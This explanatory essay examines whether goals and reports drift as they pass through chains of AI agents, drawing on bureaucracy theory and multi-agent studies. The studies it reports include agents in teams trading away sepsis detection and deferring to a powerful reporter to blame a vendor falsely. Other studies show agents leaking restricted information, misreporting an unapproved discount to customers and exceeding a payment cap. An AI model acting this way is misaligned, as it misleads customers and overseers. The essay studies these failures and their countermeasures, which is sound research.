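The way the system works plausibly explains Gemini's result. A biased predictor disagrees with the statistical model more often, which sends more cases to the judge, and an unbiased judge can correct them. If only the judge is biased, it gets few cases and can't do much harm. The safeguard fails when both are biased, because the predictor sends many cases to the judge and the judge decides them in favor of the same group.

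These biases were strong and introduced deliberately, so the experiment can't show what happens with weak natural leanings. But it shows that a source of judgment that doesn't share the agents' bias can protect the group, as long as the agent that settles disagreements doesn't share it either.

### When nobody checks the whole

A group can also behave worse than its members even when no preference grows stronger. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming task among eight coders.

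In one task, the program had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

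Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on the other.

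The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on its own part, and teams less often ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, or tried to fix it. The teams did worse even though the researchers counted a team as having tested the program if any of its nine agents had.

On average, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap fell to 4 points, so these behaviors accounted for 84% of the original gap. In the news task, they accounted for only 16%. Neither result proves that the behaviors caused the gap, because the researchers didn't assign them at random.

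This problem can arise without a long chain, from a single division of the work. Passing on every message perfectly wouldn't help if no agent treats the finished program as its responsibility. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file.

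## Would long relays in organizations of AI agents drift?

In a company staffed by AI agents, goals would travel down through levels of delegation and results would travel back up, and agents might rewrite both at every level. The worry is that such a company could end up acting on a leaning that none of its agents holds strongly. The argument has five premises:

1. Agents pass on rewritten summaries instead of originals.
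2. Each rewriting shifts the content in some direction.
3. The shifts share a direction across agents.
4. Nothing restores the original.
5. What drifts affects what the organization does.

Each premise has its own countermeasure, and any countermeasure that worked perfectly would block the conclusion. In practice, each premise holds to some degree, and more for some kinds of content than for others.

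### What bureaucracies lose between levels

Researchers who study human organizations made most of this argument decades ago. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from evidence and passing on only the conclusion. For example, a clerk who reads forty complaints may report that customers dislike a new form. A manager who gets only this report can't tell how many customers complained or how sure the clerk was, and has little choice but to treat the conclusion as a fact.

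The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that orders lose content at every level, so a large bureaucracy does many things nobody at the top wants. Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that officials play up news that makes them look good and play down the rest, so reports become more favorable as they move up.

Oliver Williamson modeled such losses in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He cited Bartlett's transmission chains as evidence, including one in which successive copies turned a drawing of an owl into a cat. In the model, each level carries out a fraction α of what the level above intends, so αⁿ remains after n levels. After ten levels, 60% remains if α is 95%, and 35% if α is 90%. If every manager supervises s people, adding a level multiplies the workforce by about s but the useful output by only αs, which eventually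 makes further growth unprofitable.

Williamson's losses compound but have no direction. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a theorem about the same kind of loss among AI agents. If an agent's vote is right more often than wrong, each handover preserves a fraction γ of that advantage, and no new evidence enters, then γᴸ of the advantage remains after L handovers. With γ at 95%, ten handovers again leave 60%. Such a relay weakens whatever it carries, so the theorem counts against the idea that repetition alone amplifies a bias.

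But the theorem doesn't cover errors that are more likely in one direction than in the other. Suppose a handover turns "no" into "yes" 4% of the time and "yes" into "no" 1% of the time. The influence of the original answer fades as fast as if both errors had a probability of 2.5%. But after ten handovers, a "no" has become a "yes" in 32% of chains, and a "yes" has become a "no" in 8%. With equal error rates, both figures would be 20%. A fidelity of 95% therefore doesn't show whether an organization drifts, because drift depends on whether errors lead to one answer more often than the other.

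The comparison between officials and agents is also inexact because real relays don't lose a constant share at each level. The library story lost about two-thirds of its details in 20 steps, which is close to what keeping 95% per step predicts. At that rate, less than one of the 26 details would have been left after 100 steps, but about nine survived. For hedges, 95% is far too high, since half were gone after one step.

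Officials also distort reports to protect their careers and budgets. Agents have neither, but they may still defer to rank. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated office workflows with ten models at a time. In one workflow, a reporter falsely told an agent reviewing an incident that an outside vendor had caused it. The reviewers publicly blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the reporter was an intern and in 20.0% when the reporter was a vice president with power over them. They also opened fewer evidence records when the reporter was the vice president. A follow-up with 48 runs suggested that the reporter's power mattered rather than the title, but the sample was too small to be sure (p = 0.07).

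Other differences between agents and officials could increase or reduce drift. Officials have rival interests and long memories, so someone may notice that an order contradicts last quarter's. Copies of one model lack both unless their designers provide them. But an agent can easily forward a complete document, and the next one can read it in seconds, whereas the head of a ministry can't read everything the ministry's clerks have read.

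Downs listed remedies for distortion in human bureaucracies, such as using outside sources, skipping levels, correcting for known biases and putting messages into a form that is hard to distort. The countermeasures for AI agents are similar.

### Summaries instead of originals

Current agent systems do pass on summaries, mostly by design. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a main agent can hand a task to a subagent that has its own context. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the subagent "returns only the summary". OpenAI also recommends summaries over raw output, because clutter can make the main agent less reliable. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes this kind of delegation as a way around the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

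Some systems also withhold the user's original request from lower-level agents. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), the lead agent's prompt forbids it to give the user's question to the search agent and tells it to ask for single facts instead. A search agent asked for a company's founding date then cannot notice that the user meant a different company with the same name.

However, these relays are short. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed a default nesting depth of one, so subagents didn't create further subagents. Claude Code had a similar restriction until June 2026, when a new version allowed up to five levels, according to claudefa.st. The agent platform OpenClaw has a default of five levels, which is also the maximum, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

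At five levels, a goal passes through five handovers on the way down and the result through five on the way up, so Williamson's 60% for ten levels would apply. In CoderClaw, a similar system, each level sees only the reports from the level directly below, so the main agent can receive a summary of summaries. These figures are upper limits, though. The documents don't include data on how deep delegation usually goes, and many tasks probably need only one level. Even the maximum of ten handovers is far below the 50 or 100 steps of the laboratory chains.

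Long relays can also form within a single agent, and this is probably the most realistic way for them to form today. When a long session no longer fits into a model's context, many systems replace the older part with a summary, and later fold that summary into the next one. An agent that works on a project for weeks could go through dozens of these rewrites, and a limit on nesting would not prevent them.

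The best objection to the first premise is that later agents can often go back to the source. A Claude Code subagent starts in the same folder as the main agent, so it can open the same files. But an instruction the user gave in conversation may not be in any file. Agents also don't always use the access they have. In another workflow by Ma and colleagues, a specialist agent could ask what the person behind a request had permission to see. It didn't ask in any of 90 runs, and in 70 of them restricted information reached someone who should not have had it.

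The countermeasure is to include the source in every agent's prompt. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend passing on file paths instead of retellings, because retellings lose links, qualifiers and open questions first. This is advice rather than a finding, but *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* tests something close to it experimentally.

That study used 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. One of them had two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and an agent had to work out, among other things, that two of the lamps showed the correct settings for the dials. In the basic chain, each of eight agents played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Variants changed what the agents could read. These are the average scores, out of 5, that GPT-6.1 Sol reached in the last four rounds of the ten worlds where its basic chain lost the most:

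| What the writer of each note could read | What the next agent received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The previous note and its own round | A 300-character note | 1.65 |
| The records of all rounds so far | A 300-character note | 3.47 |
| (No notes) | The records of all earlier rounds | 4.29 |
| (One agent played all eight rounds) | Everything | 4.24 |

In the ten worst worlds, the chain whose writers could read the full record recovered 70% of what the basic chain had lost compared with a single agent. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82%, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra recovered 40%. These percentages may be slightly too high, because choosing the worst worlds also picks out some where the basic chain was merely unlucky. Over all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 61%.

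Changing the writer's instructions barely helped. Asking for a revision of the previous note raised the score from 1.65 to 1.98, and asking for a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open points lowered it to 1.57. Notes of up to 1,500 characters scored much higher, at 3.83, presumably because they had room for observations that nobody could explain yet.

This experiment measured lost knowledge rather than a shift in one direction, but attaching the source should work at least as well against accumulated drift. If the eighth agent writes from the original, its summary contains the leaning of one rewriting instead of eight. Judgments are the exception, because an agent that reads the source may still give weight to its predecessor's opinion. In the candidate experiment by Li and colleagues, all the agents could read the applicants' descriptions, and most chains still became more decisive.

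### Whether every rewriting moves the text

A third workflow by Ma and colleagues began with a meeting in which a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% customer discount that the pricing committee had not approved. Over a few handovers, agents then wrote a summary of the deal, an entry in the customer database, a sales forecast and an email to the customer. In one run, the summary left out that the committee still had to decide, the database listed the request as reviewed, and the email presented the discount as approved.

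Across ten models and 150 runs, 25% of the final emails were wrong about whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. A judge model also checked each document along the way. These are the shares of documents that misstated each kind of information:

| | Deal summary | Database entry | Forecast | Email draft | Final email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How certain a statement was | 94% | 55% | 54% | 37% | 36% |
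| Whether anyone had made a decision | 2% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 25% |
| Which issues were still open | 18% | 31% | 18% | 35% | 34% |

Almost every summary got the certainty wrong at the first handover, which supports the second premise. But the errors didn't grow steadily. Errors about certainty became less common in later documents, while errors about the decision jumped at the database entry and then stayed level. The decision most often first changed in the entry's status field. So in this workflow, a single poorly suited form seems to have done more harm than accumulated drift.

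Zeng's relay experiment is the best objection to the claim that long relays would drift. Its strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in a work brief over six steps, and most of the small loss occurred when the first agent put the brief into the required format. That is about 99.5% per step, and at that rate ten levels would keep 95%. But the task was easy in one respect, because each agent only had to restate the facts. In another experiment that Zeng cites, agents had to transform the content, and the accuracy of delegated work fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Real organizations transform content all the time, such as when they turn a goal into a plan and the plan into a list of tasks.

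Mohamed and colleagues tested two obvious countermeasures to drift, stricter prompts and lower temperatures. They had Llama-3.1-8B translate 30 news articles into another language and back, 100 times. Stricter prompts preserved more facts. The loosest prompt only asked for a translation, while the strictest also told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail.

The temperature test used chains that went through French, at five settings. At a temperature of almost zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At 1.0, it kept falling for the whole chain. A low temperature can therefore make the second premise nearly false after the first few steps, but it doesn't correct the errors made in those steps. Both tests also used a single small model, so they are weak evidence of how much today's models would gain.

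A fixed template is another kind of tight instruction. When Zeng's weak model relayed the brief in free prose, the share of facts it kept fell by 21.8 percentage points between the first step and the sixth. With a template that had set fields for people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions, the share fell by only 4.7 points, although the model lost more facts when it first filled in the template. But the template had no field for how certain a statement was or who had merely suggested it. As the database entry shows, a form can also force an undecided matter into a category that doesn't fit. A caveat would probably be more likely to survive if it had its own field, but no one has tested this.

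### Whether the shifts point the same way

A long relay would drift only if its agents tended to shift the text in the same direction. The evidence for a shared direction is strongest for tone, since the toxicity attractors in the telephone-game study were in almost the same place for all the models. There is also some evidence for wording. Wang and colleagues used Llama3-8B to calculate how predictable each paraphrase was in chains written by other models. The paraphrases became increasingly predictable, which suggests that the models were moving toward shared wording.

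The evidence is weaker for content that matters to an organization. All ten models in the discount workflow sent some customers false information, but the rate varied from 7% to 60%. The models also didn't necessarily err in the same direction, because an email can wrongly promise a discount or wrongly deny that anyone has approved it.

An organization of AI agents could drift even if its agents have different roles, because the effects of those roles won't necessarily cancel out. Some roles may partly offset others, as sales and legal staff might in a company. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the reviewers mostly weakened the preferences they received.

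Using models with different leanings is meant to make the third premise false. In theory, a mixed chain should settle at an average of its members' attractors, weighted by how strongly each one pulls. Mohamed and colleagues found that mixing models did not consistently help preserve facts. In translations through French, a mixture of two models did slightly worse than either model alone. When the models rephrased English articles, mixing two of them increased the loss of facts, and mixing three increased it further. Adding a third model to a translation chain with several languages slowed the loss at first but made no difference after 100 rounds.

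These results are expected for facts. If one model omits the price and another omits the date, the reader gets neither. By contrast, one model's tendency to raise certainty can offset another's tendency to lower it. Mixing models is therefore a poor remedy for lost content, but it could plausibly reduce drift in tone or certainty, which has not been tested.

Using different models may also help by making agents less likely to repeat each other. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had three agents judge in sequence whether an elected official in Taiwan should lose office in a recall vote. An agent repeated its predecessor's position exactly in 76% of cases when both were the same model, and in 53% when they were different models. However, the choice and order of models in a chain made no measurable difference to how far an outside influence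 carried.

### What could bring the original back

That influence came from ten public comments, mostly in favor of recall, that only the first agent read. All three agents had the same background material about the case. On a scale from −1 to 1, the comments moved the first agent's position by 0.171, the second agent's by 0.105 and the third agent's by 0.078. The shift therefore shrank by more than half over two handovers.

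Hsu and colleagues attribute this to agents returning to their own reading of the evidence. When an agent received a position that differed from the one it would have reached alone, it moved an average of 24% of the way back toward its own. The explanation is plausible, but every agent in the study had the evidence, so the study could not compare them with agents that lacked it. Chains of three are also too short to show whether the shift would eventually disappear.

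This helps with errors that enter at one point, but it protects less against a leaning that all the agents share. Even without any comments, the three models leaned against recall, at −0.18 on average, and an agent that returns to its own reading of the evidence keeps its own leaning. If every agent has the evidence, the organization should therefore end up about as biased as a single agent, rather than drifting further.

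A regular check against the original would do more. Suppose each step moves the text a fraction k of the way toward the attractor, and checks move it a fraction c of the way back toward the original, on average per step. The text settles where the two shifts balance, at

k / (k + c)

of the distance from the original to the attractor. In the chains about sweeteners, the pull was about 2.5% per step. Without checks, 100 such steps cover 92% of the distance. With checks that undo 10% of the deviation at each step, the text never gets further than 20%, however long the relay is. The slowness that makes weak drift hard to notice also makes it easy to hold back.

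The check has to compare the text with something outside the chain. A reviewer who sees only the latest version can polish it but can't know that a caveat is missing, and in Zeng's relays a wrong name usually survived to the end. Even ordinary workflows correct many errors. In the discount workflow, 60 of the 96 errors that appeared during a handover were gone by the final email, and the other 36 reached the customer.

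Ma and colleagues also tested repairs. One AI agent diagnosed each type of failure, another changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. The researchers ran the repaired workflow 20 times with one fixed model setup. Wrong information about the discount still reached the customer in 3 of the 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 36%. This includes the original rate of 25%, so the test doesn't show that the repair worked.

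By contrast, restricted information leaked in 78% of the original runs but in none of the 20 runs where the workflow passed the requester's permissions along with the request. A program can check a permission against a list more easily than it can check whether a sentence still means what someone said in a meeting.

Software development has the best outside checks, because a test runs the program itself and doesn't depend on anyone's description of it. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also recommends having an independent subagent verify changes before they become final. Strategy documents and reports on morale have no comparable test. To check them, someone would have to go back to the original or talk to the people concerned, and periodic checks by people have only been proposed for relays of this kind.

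### From the text to what the organization does

Probably the best objection to the fifth premise is that a text can drift a long way without changing any decision. Readers of the relayed library story knew far fewer facts, but their support for the project didn't reliably change. Many of an organization's actions also depend on things that no agent rewrites, such as access rights, budgets and test results.

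Some drift does reach the outside world, though. A customer who receives an email promising an 18% discount will expect to get it. The reasons agents pass along seem to matter more than their verdicts. When agents in the recall study passed on only a position and a level of confidence, later agents ended up 0.021 from the positions they would have reached alone. When they also passed on their reasons, the distance was 0.097. The reasons rarely repeated the comments' claims, so searching the messages for those claims would mostly have turned up nothing.

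An organization can also break a rule even though each member stays within its own limits and no text drifts. In another workflow by Ma and colleagues, five service agents could each compensate a customer up to a personal limit. Their combined payments exceeded the company's cap in 78% of runs. After a repair, this happened in none of 20 runs. The problem was that nobody kept track of the total, so tighter control over messages would not have addressed it.

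The last countermeasure is to keep goals out of the relayed text. Agents can read the organization's goals and limits from a fixed document that none of them may rewrite, so the messages between them contain only the work. Claude Code has something like this in CLAUDE.md, a file with standing instructions for a project. Most subagents load it automatically. The two built-in ones for exploring code and planning start without it to save time and money, so a limit that appears only in that file would not reach them.

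No one has yet tested this separation for goals in a long relay. The nearest evidence is the repair that carried permissions along with each request, and the finding by Srinivasan and colleagues that written safety requirements helped teams of coders. Even with a fixed document, someone still has to turn "reduce waiting times" into a task for a particular agent, and every such translation rewrites the goal.

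### Blandness and goals

Drift toward blandness is easy to confuse with drift toward a goal. A text drifts toward blandness when it loses what made it distinctive and ends up calm, moderately certain and neatly organized, like much else the model writes. It drifts toward a goal when it comes to favor a particular outcome, such as growth over safety or keeping a system running over shutting it down.

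Nearly all the evidence from long chains concerns drift toward blandness. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe a shared default of moderate confidence, muted emotion and analytical structure, and the abusive comments in the telephone-game study became polite. None of these relay experiments gave the agents a goal of their own and measured whether it changed. The chains of judges became more decisive, but they had only four agents, and decisiveness is not a goal. The false promises to customers are closer to a change of goal because they would help to close a sale, but they arose within a few handovers rather than accumulating slowly.

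The alarming version of the argument, in which a faint shared desire grows into the policy of a whole organization, is still theoretical. A shared leaning toward some outcome could accumulate in the same way as a leaning toward politeness, but it is an open question whether today's models have such leanings and whether these would survive repeated rewriting.

Blandness can be harmful in an organization, however. An urgent warning passed up the chain may reach the top as a calm list of considerations. An instruction passed down may lose its exceptions and conditions first, which makes its goal more extreme. The organization could then pursue that goal as if nothing else mattered, even though no agent had any leaning toward it.

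### A goal with a caveat, eight levels down

The following example uses invented texts and numbers. An executive agent sets a quarterly goal for a customer support department. The goal passes through eight agents, each of which rewrites it for the level below, and a worker agent acts on the eighth version. No agent below the first level sees the original.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | This quarter, cut the average time to resolve a ticket from 30 hours to 20. Close a ticket only when the customer confirms that the problem is solved. If the two conflict, miss the target. |
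| 2 | Cut the average resolution time from 30 hours to 20 this quarter, while making sure that customers confirm the solution. |
| 4 | Cut the average resolution time to 20 hours this quarter while maintaining customer satisfaction. |
| 6 | This quarter's priority is to resolve tickets within 20 hours and provide good service. |
| 8 | Resolve every ticket within 20 hours. |

Each version is a fair summary of the one before. But by version 2, the rule about which aim comes first has been reduced to the word "while". By version 4, a checkable condition has become a vague goal of satisfaction, and by version 6, an average has become a limit for each ticket. As a result, a worker agent now closes a 19-hour-old ticket if the customer hasn't replied, even though none of the agents preferred speed to solving problems.

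If each of eight levels preserves the caveat with a probability of 85%, the caveat reaches the worker in 27% of cases. If the original travels with every message and the worker reads it, the worker misses the caveat only by overlooking that sentence. At the same reliability, the worker then sees the caveat in 85% of cases, regardless of the number of levels.

Even partial use of the source helps a great deal. If each of the eight agents consults the original only half of the time and otherwise relies on the latest version, and the worker sees only the eighth version, the chance that this version still contains the caveat is

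p = 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5p)

once the relay has settled, which gives 74%.

Attaching the original gives the worker two conflicting instructions, one from its direct superior to resolve every ticket within 20 hours and one from eight levels up to miss the target if necessary. Agents that defer to whoever has power over them may follow their direct superior's. The organization therefore also needs a standing rule that the original takes precedence, and every agent has to be able to read it.
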